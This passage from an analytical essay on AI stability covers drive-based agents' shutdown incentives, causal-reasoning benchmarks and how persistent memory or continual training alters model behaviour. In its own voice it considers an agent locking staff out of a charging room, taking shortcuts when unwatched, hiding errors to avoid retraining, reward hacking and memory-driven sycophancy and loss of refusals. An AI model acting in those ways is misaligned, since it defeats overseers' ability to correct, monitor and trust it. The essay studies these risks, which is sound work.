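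A better reply is that needs have limits. A company that wants to sell shoes can always sell more, but a full battery is full. The mathematics of the drive supports this. When an agent's rewards over $T$ steps are added together, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T) \;\leq\; \beta D_0$$

The inequality holds because the drive cannot fall below zero. However much energy the agent gathers, its total reward cannot exceed the value of satisfying its initial need. Discounting later rewards, as Yoshida and Man do, does not change this limit. In their corridor world, too much energy raises the drive just as too little does, so hoarding food inside its body would make the agent worse off.

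If the agent is exactly at its set point, $D_0$ is zero, and the total reward it can earn by continuing to run is at most zero. It then has no reason to resist being switched off if the designers treat being off as neutral, but a strong reason if they treat it as an empty battery. An agent with a low battery can gain by staying on in either case, so the safest time to switch it off would be just after it had recharged.

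But a set point limits how much energy an agent seeks without limiting how certain it tries to be of getting it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the staff forget to plug a robot in. If the robot plans far enough ahead and expects to stay on, it can improve its prospects by cutting that chance to 0.1%, perhaps by repeatedly reminding the staff or by locking them out of the charging room. The gain shrinks as the risk does, so even a modest penalty for interfering with people might outweigh it, but the designers would have to get that penalty right too. We can't tell from Yoshida and Man's results how strong the motive would be in practice, because their agents have no way to act on the people who run the simulation.

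Limiting the robot's hunger would also leave its work goals without a limit. Byrnes points out that even removing hunger and pain from the design would not solve the problem, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same conflict. This applies to language-model agents as much as to LeCun's design. Internal embodiment would therefore add a motive for self-protection without replacing the motives that come from the work.

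Kadambi and colleagues propose a test in which an agent would have to keep its energy level and temperature steady by resting or looking for food, even when that interfered with its task. The test makes the conflict with human control explicit, because a high score would require the agent to put its own condition ahead of what people had asked it to do. This would sometimes be useful, for example if a robot stopped before its motor overheated. But engineers can get the same result more simply with a fixed rule that sends the robot to its charger at 15% battery and shuts down a hot motor, plus a switch that lets the operator override it. The robot's planning then doesn't have to treat a full battery as a goal.

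## Do language models reason about causes, and would causal models make them more stable?

A robot that reminds the staff to plug it in relies on the causal belief that somebody will act if it speaks. Mumuni and Mumuni list causality among the things language models lack. The best recent models can work out the causes in systems they have not seen before, though other models often fail. It is less clear that causal knowledge makes a system safer, because an agent can use it for any purpose, including avoiding correction.

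### One drug and three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactuals concern how a particular case would have turned out if one thing had been different.

Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

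| Patients | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| All, in the hospital's records | 58% | 72% |
| All, if everyone or no one took the drug | 70% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the third row might conclude that the drug does harm. In fact it adds ten points in both groups, and the treated patients do worse because 80% of them were severely ill to begin with. To predict an intervention, one has to weight the groups by their share of all patients instead of their share of those whom doctors chose to treat:

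$$P(r \mid d) = \sum_s P(r \mid d, s)\,P(s \mid d), \qquad P(r \mid \mathrm{do}(d)) = \sum_s P(r \mid d, s)\,P(s)$$

Here $r$ is recovery, $d$ is the drug, $s$ is severity, and $\mathrm{do}(d)$ means that somebody gives the drug regardless of the patient's condition. For treated patients, the left-hand sum is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 90 = 58\%$ and the right-hand sum is $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 90 = 70\%$.

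A doctor cannot tell from the numbers alone which calculation to use. If the drug caused the severe form, the same figures would mean that it cuts the recovery rate from 72% to 58%. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, records which factor causes which.

Would a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it? If the drug never prevents a recovery, the 40% of severe patients who would recover untreated are all among the 50% who would recover with it, so the chance is 40/50, or 80%. If the drug cures some patients but prevents others from recovering, the chance could be anything from zero to 80%. Even a perfect trial could not determine the chance, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

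### Puzzles that supply the evidence

In 2023 researchers released two large sets of causal questions for language models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes one of them, CLadder, which has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on all three levels. Each question gives a causal graph and some probabilities, often as a short story, and a program calculates the right answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 52% and GPT-4 scored 62% in the original study, where guessing would score about 50%.

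In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to later models.

| System | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 94% |
| Random forest | 87% | – |

The last row is a simple statistical method that combines many small decision trees. Clarke and colleagues gave it only superficial clues, such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appeared. It did well because CLadder's program leaves patterns in the questions. Comparing the first two probabilities gives the answer to many questions about the effect of a treatment. In the hospital example, that trick would give the wrong answer, since 58% is less than 72%.

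Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal graph, the background conditions or both from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right every time until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was wrong almost every time. The researchers think the models most likely learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

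These experiments show that CLadder is a poor test, but the models may still be able to reason about causes. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated their own causal questions and found that a calculation from a lower level correctly answered 58% of those about interventions and counterfactuals. A model that fell back on a plain comparison when the graph was missing would still get such questions right. Memorised patterns also do not easily explain GPT-5.2's 15-point gain when it reasoned before answering.

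Clarke and colleagues also found that every commercial model they tried scored at chance on CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions. That result is hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues class the questions as ambiguous, and because the models had to answer in one word, though some could reason first. The random forest still reached 79%.

Each item in Corr2Cause, the other set from 2023, lists which variables are correlated and which are not, then gives a causal claim for the model to accept or reject. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced the set with more than 200,000 items. Correlations sometimes reveal causes. Suppose that rain and the garden sprinkler are uncorrelated, but wet grass is correlated with both. If nothing relevant is missing from the list, rain and the sprinkler must each cause the wet grass, because if wet grass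 caused either of them, the two would be correlated.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compares models by F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. GPT-4 had scored 29, against 20 for guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 66, and 84 when separate prompts took it through the stages of a standard algorithm. Even the prompt used for the score of 66 listed the algorithm's steps, so that result is not due to the model alone. Models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause scored higher still but were fragile. One fell from 95 to 55 when researchers paraphrased the questions.

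### Finding the causes in an unfamiliar system

In tests like CLadder, the question contains everything the model needs to answer it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests don't measure whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies a causal claim at all. A model can also answer many everyday causal questions by recalling what people have written. Several tests from 2026 avoid this by using a newly invented system each time, so the model has to discover how the system works.

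*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a simulated population whose variables had random strings for names. An agent could buy observations or, at a higher price, experiments in which it set some variables itself. It then had to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects.

To find direct causes, an agent has to vary one thing while keeping the others fixed. Suppose a wall switch turns on a heater, and the heater warms a room. Flipping the switch warms the room, but not if somebody keeps the heater off, so the switch affects the room only through the heater.

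GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 systems of one comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble, mainly because it chose poor experiments. Given data from well-controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when the experiments let the other variables vary. When given the causal graph and asked only to measure the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

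Three models that had never run a controlled experiment on their own began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure. They then found the exact causes 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. These models apparently had some of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it without a reminder. Similarly, the models that Chlapanis and colleagues studied could rate abstract words better than they used them. The test is easier than most real research in that the agent can observe every relevant variable.

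*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when a question can't be answered. It used imaginary studies, each with a story and a table of data, and in some of them no amount of data could answer the question. The hospital would be such a case if nobody had recorded severity, because the records would show 58% and 72% with no way to tell whether the drug helped. Every model could work out the causal graph from the story. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could settle a question when they couldn't, and models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination, that tests which give no credit for declining teach models to guess, may apply here too.

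Leban and colleagues also ran each test three times, which directly measures one kind of stability. On 34 pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 94% on all three attempts. Kimi K3 passed 82% at least once but only 53% all three times. Both are language models, so consistency can improve greatly without a different kind of system.

Somewhat older models did poorly at recovering whole causal graphs. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Deb, Shah and Krishnan found that a classical algorithm beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and that GPT-5.4 scored about the same as a graph drawn at random. They present these results mainly as a check on the benchmark itself. In *CausaLab* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that agents often stopped collecting evidence too soon. *CausaLab* scored predictions separately from the recovered mechanism, because an agent can predict correctly with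 the wrong causal model.

People make such mistakes too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had adults and language models experiment with a machine that switched on when certain objects were on it. In the harder version, it needed all of the right objects at once. Of 51 adults who chose their own tests, 34 worked out both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 attempts, while the weakest model succeeded once. In its successful attempts, GPT-5 used about 10 tests on average, compared with 11 for people, though the six best people needed only 8 or 9.

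Adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who watched someone else's tests. Only 12% succeeded among those who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. This supports the idea that learning about causes depends on seeing the results of one's own actions. But an agent without a body can also see the results of its own actions if it runs experiments through a text interface.

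### Why a robust agent must know about causes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's average utility (a numerical score for outcomes) falls short of the best possible. For every change $\sigma$ to the environment, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ must satisfy

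$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy after that change and $\delta$ is the regret allowed. An observer who knows only the agent's policies and its utility function can then reconstruct a causal model whose probabilities $P'$ are close to the true ones:

$$\left| P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \right| \;\leq\; \gamma(\delta)$$

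Here $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ is the set of values of its direct causes. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local change to the environment, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value, and with random mixtures of these changes. It may know which change has occurred.
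- Its decision does not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, as when a forecaster predicts the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could drop this restriction.
- No single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent would need to know nothing about the one it was in.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a cause never affects the average utility.

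The proof works out what an agent knows from the point at which its decision changes. Suppose an agent decides whether to bring a boat in or leave it out. Bringing it in costs 2, and leaving it out costs 10 if there is a storm and nothing otherwise, so the agent should bring it in when the chance of a storm is above 20%. It cannot see the weather. An experimenter tells it that, with probability $q$, someone has pushed the barometer's needle down, and that otherwise someone has created a storm (which is easy in mathematics). If the chance of a storm is $p$ when someone pushes the needle down, the overall chance is

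$$q\,p + (1 - q)$$

The agent brings the boat in when $q$ is 0, because a storm is certain, and leaves it out when $q$ is 1, provided $p$ is below 20%. It switches at some point in between, $q^*$, where the overall chance of a storm is 20%, so $p = 1 - 0.8/q^*$. If the agent switches at 0.889, then $p$ is about 10%. The experimenter repeats this with the needle pushed up. If the agent switches at the same point, pushing the needle does not affect storms.

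An agent that had learned only the pattern might put the chance of a storm at 60% after someone pushed the needle down. It would bring the boat in, for a loss of 2, when leaving it out would have meant an average loss of 1. Its regret is the difference, 1, which an agent can avoid only by treating the needle as a sign of storms and not a cause. The full proof applies the same method to one variable after another, working back from the utility along each chain of causes.

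Richens and colleagues later studied agents whose actions do change the environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can reach a wide range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. An agent that optimizes only for the next step can act perfectly without such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to randomness and to agents that see only part of their environment.

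### Must designers build causal structure in?

Neither result depends on the agent's architecture, so a language model that coped with enough kinds of change would already contain the information in a causal model. The theorems support the critics' view that causal knowledge matters, but they count against the further claim that designers must build it in.

They do not establish that today's language models have good causal models. No system performs well under every possible change, and a model that fails because "hard" is missing from "hard-working" falls far short of that. An agent also cannot learn causes from just any data. The hospital's figures fit both a drug that helps and a drug that harms, and more records of the same kind would not show which it is. Language models have some advantage here because the text they learn from includes reports of experiments and people's explanations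 of why things happened.

There is some direct evidence that networks learn models of this kind. Richens and Everitt cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position, even when that position was unlike any in its training.

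Ordinary training on new data can also improve causal reasoning, without any change to a model's architecture. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 67,000 causal problems, and its accuracy on new ones rose from 25% to 53%. GPT-5.4-mini, without this training, scored 46%. The fine-tuned models also did about 20% better on measures of consistency between their written reasoning and their answers in medical, legal and other tasks, which may make them somewhat easier to check.

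A designer might still want built-in causal structure because the system might learn from fewer examples and people would know where to find its causal model. In Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs, for example, a person can read the causal assumptions in the code.

### Steadier in pursuit of what?

A causal model does bring one kind of stability, because it lets a system adjust its predictions when conditions change. Suppose the hospital begins to assign the drug by lottery. A system that has learned only from the old records will predict that 58% of treated patients recover, but the true figure is now 70%. A system with the right causal model can work this out in advance by removing the link between severity and treatment from its model. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that an agent with a complete and accurate causal model can find the best policy after any such change, and that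 small errors in the model lead to only small regret.

Their proof covers any utility function defined on the variables in the model, including badly chosen ones. Suppose the hospital's director scores a system by the recovery rate of the patients who receive the drug. The system can raise its score from 58% to 90% by giving the drug only to mild patients. Recovery across the whole hospital would stay at 65%, whereas giving the drug to everyone would raise it to 70%. A system with a good grasp of causes would find this form of reward hacking and adjust it whenever the mix of patients changed, while one with a poor grasp might never find it.

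The causal model makes the system more stable in the narrow sense that it reliably scores high under new conditions. But stability as a safety property means acceptable behaviour, which still depends on what the score rewards. None of the causal benchmarks measures whether behaviour is acceptable. GPT-6 Astra's perfect result with Liu and colleagues' invented variables shows that it can work out what causes what, but not how it would use that knowledge.

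### Drawing an agent's incentives

Designers can use causal models to analyse a system from the outside. Richens and Everitt represent decisions with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. Everitt and colleagues used such diagrams in 2021 to work out which parts of the world an agent has a reason to control. For a single decision, the agent can have a reason to control something as a means to its goal only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. Take a news feed whose utility depends on clicks:

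$$\text{posts shown} \;\rightarrow\; \text{reader's opinions} \;\rightarrow\; \text{clicks}$$

If readers with extreme opinions click more, a system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to make opinions more extreme, although nobody told it to. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from readers' original opinions. The system's posts cannot change those original opinions, so it would no longer have an incentive to manipulate readers.

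This kind of analysis works even if the agent has no explicit causal model, but the designers have to draw the right diagram. If they leave out an arrow, they may miss an incentive. For a language model, the diagram can show what training rewards, but the finished model may have learned to pursue something else.

Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract the causal model from the agent itself. Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation rely on causal models, and their theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent has one. *General agents contain world models* similarly proposes using extracted models to debug an agent's behaviour. This is still far from a practical check on a language model. Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 simulated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables. The procedure also relies on the agent's choices,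 so it could produce a wrong model of an agent that recognised the test and chose differently.

### Knowing when somebody is watching

An agent's causal model can include the people who supervise it. Suppose that during training a reviewer reads the agent's log and penalises any shortcut. An agent that has learned only that shortcuts are followed by penalties will avoid shortcuts everywhere. If an agent has a more accurate model, in which the penalty depends on the reviewer, and its only goal is a high score, it will take the shortcut when nobody reads the log.

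The calculation is the same as in the boat problem, with a reviewer in place of the storm. If an agent gains 2 points by taking a shortcut and loses 10 if it is caught, the shortcut raises its expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. An agent without a causal model could learn to take shortcuts when detection is unlikely if its training included both reviewed and unreviewed work. With a causal model, it could work this out in a new job where it had never taken a shortcut or been caught. Better causal knowledge would then make its behaviour less stable, because the behaviour would vary with the supervision.

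In tests by Højmark and colleagues, whether the late copy of o3 kept its promise already depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A more accurate causal model would help such a system work out which action the grader rewarded, but it would not make the system more honest.

Suppose an agent can predict that its developers will retrain it if it reports an error. If it shares their aims, it has a reason to report the error so that they can fix it. If it has other aims and expects the retraining to remove them, it has a reason to hide the error. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is an attempt to keep the causal knowledge behind such predictions while leaving out the goals that would give a system these reasons.

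## Does persistent memory make an AI more stable or less?

A system that learns what causes what in a new job must remember it to use that knowledge the following week. But remembering also changes the system, so the assistant people use in June may differ from the one its developers tested in January. Most people would still expect an assistant that remembers last month's decisions to behave more steadily than one that starts afresh every morning.

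Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight to a conference because, for once, she is paying for it herself. The assistant wrongly concludes that she always wants the cheapest option. How much trouble this causes depends on where the assistant stores that conclusion.

### Four places to keep a mistake

The context window is all the text a language model draws on each time it produces a token, including the current conversation and the results of its tools. New text enters the window as it arrives. Rao and colleagues note that accuracy drops sharply when the relevant information is in the middle of a long window. The window empties when the session ends, so the resulting mistakes don't carry over to the next session.

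Stored text lasts longer. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory systems use it. A program extracts short notes from a conversation, such as "User wants the cheapest option". When a later request arrives, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant, often by comparing vectors for similarity, and inserts them into the context window.

A learned memory module is a block of numbers attached to a network. Through training, the network learns what to write to the block and what to read from it. Rao and colleagues cite two early examples, the Neural Turing Machine and MERLIN. The woman's supposed preference would become a pattern of numbers that nobody could interpret, although engineers could still wipe the block or detach it.

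A developer can also train the network itself on the conversation. The mistake is then stored in the weights, and the network uses those altered weights to produce every answer, without looking the mistake up.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents learn from a series of jobs, covers the lasting kinds of memory with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

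Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is whatever the system stores outside them, $e$ is new experience and $U$ is the rule for learning from it. An agent that only writes notes changes $s$ but not $\theta$.

### How brains and networks keep old knowledge

Human memory uses something like the last two kinds together. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) starts from the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between episodic memory, such as remembering a trip to Paris, and semantic memory, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France. According to one theory, the hippocampus stores an index for an episode that points to patterns in the cortex for its sights, sounds and feelings. A cue that revives some of these patterns activates the index, which revives the rest. Recalling a memory also seems to destabilise it, so the brain has to store it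 again and may change it in the process.

During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays episodes, sometimes combining pieces of several, and the cortex gradually learns from them. Artificial networks have a problem that replay can solve. Research from 1989 showed that training a network on a new task can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights is enough to show it:

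$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose both weights are 1, so that the network correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It must now learn to give 0 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training on this new task alone changes only $w_1$, which falls to 0. The network then gives 1 for the old inputs instead of 2. Replay keeps the old task in training, and if training alternates between the two tasks, the weights settle at 0 and 2, which give the right answer to both.

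Rao and colleagues propose a memory for episodes the system failed to predict, which would work in a similar way. In an offline "sleep" phase, the system would replay these episodes to the main network, in new combinations, as training data. This would keep its knowledge up to date without storing everything that happened to it, but it would also change the network's weights regularly.

### What memory does for consistency

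The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives two reasons to expect an agent with memory to behave more steadily. The agent can use a record of past work to track the current state of its task, and a stored goal keeps it from drifting from the task when each step looks sensible by itself.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether memory changes what agents do. In one session, a simulated customer might agree on a partial refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. Agents without memory never succeeded at such tasks, while agents with memory succeeded 55% to 100% of the time on the simplest ones, depending on the type of work and the type of memory.

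Agents had more trouble when the customer had revised the amount. Those that retrieved notes by similarity succeeded only 35% to 70% of the time, because old and new amounts came back together with nothing to show which was current. With a store that overwrote old facts, agents succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. Even when retrieval supplied the right value, the agents acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. These figures come from GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, but Mishra and Mishra saw the same pattern in a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5.

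Memory seems to help more as a job gets longer. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that its developers tested on chains of related tasks. In shopping, its advantage over an agent with no memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. In search, it grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. The agent with this memory system completed only 18% of chains overall. Every other memory system in the comparison did at least as much harm as good in at least one of the five environments.

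More elaborate memory is not reliably better. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer people's habits, found that complex systems did not consistently beat simple retrieval or a compressed history. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system answered 66% of questions about long chat histories, while the same model with the full history in its context window answered 67%. *AMA-Bench* (2026) attributes some failures to systems that retrieve by similarity and lose track of causes. It introduces a memory built around a graph of causes, which reached 57% accuracy, 11 points above the best alternative.

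The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary employment. Each of its 120 tasks is a sequence of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 48% of the assignments and finished all five in 23% of tasks. It used notes, and its weights stayed frozen. The low score can't be attributed to memory alone, because an agent can also fail for lack of skill.

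### Remembering what the user got wrong

Stored notes can also make a model more sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, then asked models a related question with a clear right answer. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 did so at these rates:

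| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with Mem0's notes than with the full conversation, as its rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that extracts the notes, which tends to record what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0's rate hardly depended on whether the assistant had supported the user or argued back, but it fell from 42% to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake. Replacing the notes with a summary that covered both speakers cut the rate from 41% to 13% without making the system worse at recalling facts.

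Notes could also correct a model. When a user had been right about a moral question and the model wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to adopt the user's view 87% of the time. The models followed the notes whether the user was right or wrong, so memory made their answers depend more on the user's beliefs.

The misconceptions in that study were deliberate, but real conversations can have a similar effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without information about each person. Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always have this effect.

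### Drift in stored notes

The woman's assistant has a mistaken belief about what she wants, and such beliefs can affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes suggesting that a user was, for example, thrifty or impatient. The agents then chose tool settings for professional tasks where the trait was irrelevant. All eight models chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. An assistant that believes its user always wants to save money might pick the least reliable backup for her company's records.

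Repeated summarising can make the mistake worse. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift, in which each summary loses some detail and the stored version moves further from the truth. "She wanted a cheap flight because she was paying" might become "She prefers cheap flights", and later "She is careful with money", which no longer shows that the note began with one trip.

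Notes can also weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its context window, although its weights had not changed.

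In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models records of past actions and how people had responded. For example, an agent whose records linked refunds to good ratings might offer refunds that nobody had asked for. Models including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such patterns against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. This is a form of reward hacking that requires no training. The researchers wrote the records by hand to be misleading, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

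All of this can happen without an attacker. *DriftGuard* (2026) reviews evidence that outsiders can also plant false entries in an agent's memory, and that some of these have no effect until a later session.

### Training that wears away earlier training

Changing the weights can also make a model lose the safety habits its developers instilled, because those habits are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this loss as a structural property of fine-tuning, which can occur even when the new data are harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage accumulates when a developer adapts a model to one field after another.

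Shao and colleagues observed such a decline as it happened. They had models train for 200 steps on coding problems the models set for themselves, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety fell gradually throughout. A separate agent that operated a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards.

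Replaying earlier examples during training offers some protection. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety training as a case of catastrophic forgetting and tests several standard remedies on three small language models. DER worked best. It stores earlier examples with the model's original outputs and trains the model to keep reproducing those outputs while it learns something new. DER preserved safety even when the new data included harmful material.

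This result supports the idea of a sleep phase, but Rao and colleagues' way of choosing episodes could undermine it. A model that always refuses to help with a poisoning will predict its own refusal well, so the episode would produce little surprise and might never enter the store. Training on the surprising episodes could then overwrite the habit of refusing. Designers would probably have to add examples of routine good behaviour, as the researchers did with DER.

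### How long does a safety test remain valid?

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes argues that continual learning creates a deeper problem for brain-like AI because what the system believes and wants would keep changing as it ran. If it passed a test and then spent six months learning, the result would only describe the system as it was before those six months. People could keep pausing it to test it again, but Byrnes expects a company that did so to lose out to a careless rival.

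*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen without malice. A coding assistant refuses some requests about security flaws, and users object, most of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant's weights change in response to what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, even when the user is lying. An article in Lawfare adds that behaviour a developer had removed could return in the same way. Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from everything it encounters may learn to pass the tests.

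The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats stored notes as a different case, and considers a test of a model with frozen weights valid until the next version. Shao and colleagues' results make that hard to accept. Their agent had the same weights when it refused 99% of harmful requests and when it refused 54%. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use a broader definition that covers both cases. They write the chance of each possible output as

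$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the request and $z_{s,t}$ is the system's whole internal state at turn $t$ of session $s$, including its notes and its weights. Only if $z$ never changes does the same request always have the same chances of each answer. A test with an empty memory may therefore say little about the same model with a year of notes. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* likewise argues that the goals a language model acts on may shift as it accumulates beliefs.

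Testing every user's copy after every change would be impractical. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running copies through many simulated histories before release to learn how their behaviour might change, then forecasting how each user's copy will develop. They accept that this may be very hard if small differences in experience lead to large differences later.

Certification could be easier for a system with Rao and colleagues' sleep phase than for the one Byrnes describes, which never stops learning. If the main network's weights changed only offline, developers could test the new version before deploying it and keep the old one if it failed. They would also have to test it with the episodes it had stored since the last sleep phase, because those can influence it too. Developers would still face commercial pressure to skip the testing.

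### Finding and removing the mistake

Some months after the flight, the woman asks her assistant to choose a car seat for her child, and it orders the cheapest one on the site. If the assistant keeps its memory as text, an engineer can look up which notes it retrieved for that request and find "User always wants the cheapest option". The engineer deletes the note and runs the request again. If the assistant now compares crash test results, the note was at least part of the cause. The engineer should also search for copies, because the assistant may have repeated the note in a summary or based other notes on it.

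DeChant would require this kind of access. He proposes that people be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories and detach them from the rest of the system, but that the agent be unable to edit them. The last rule seems to conflict with Mishra and Mishra's finding that a store that overwrites old facts handles changes of mind better than retrieval by similarity does. One way to satisfy both would be to let the agent add a new version of a fact while a separate program marks it as current and logs the old one.

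An engineer can read a note and still fail to predict its effect. The effect of "User always wants the cheapest option" is easy to predict. But the strategies that halved the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' agent came from ordinary programming, and a reviewer might have approved every one. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's notes when it would abandon a right answer, but the classifiers mostly did poorly. An engineer may have to find harmful notes by removing notes and rerunning requests, which is slow but possible.

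If the assistant learned the preference through its weights, there is no note to find. Training on the conversation slightly changed many weights, each of which also serves other purposes. The engineer could test saved versions of the network from before and after each update on requests where price competes with quality. A log of the training data could then narrow the search to a batch of conversations. This works only if the company kept the old versions and the log.

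Removing the mistake is harder still. Restoring the version from before the update also discards everything the network has learned since, unless the company repeats the later training without that conversation. Training on examples where the woman chose quality might correct the error, but it might also make the assistant spend too much or overwrite something else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares editing the weights directly to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. If all the company's customers share one network, the woman's cheap flight could also affect which car seats the assistant chooses for other customers.

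The engineer can search the store to confirm that a deleted note is gone, but can check a retrained network only by trying more requests. Even a thousand sensible purchases would not rule out the system buying a cheap car seat on the next one.

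## Are networks that resemble human minds and brains more robust?

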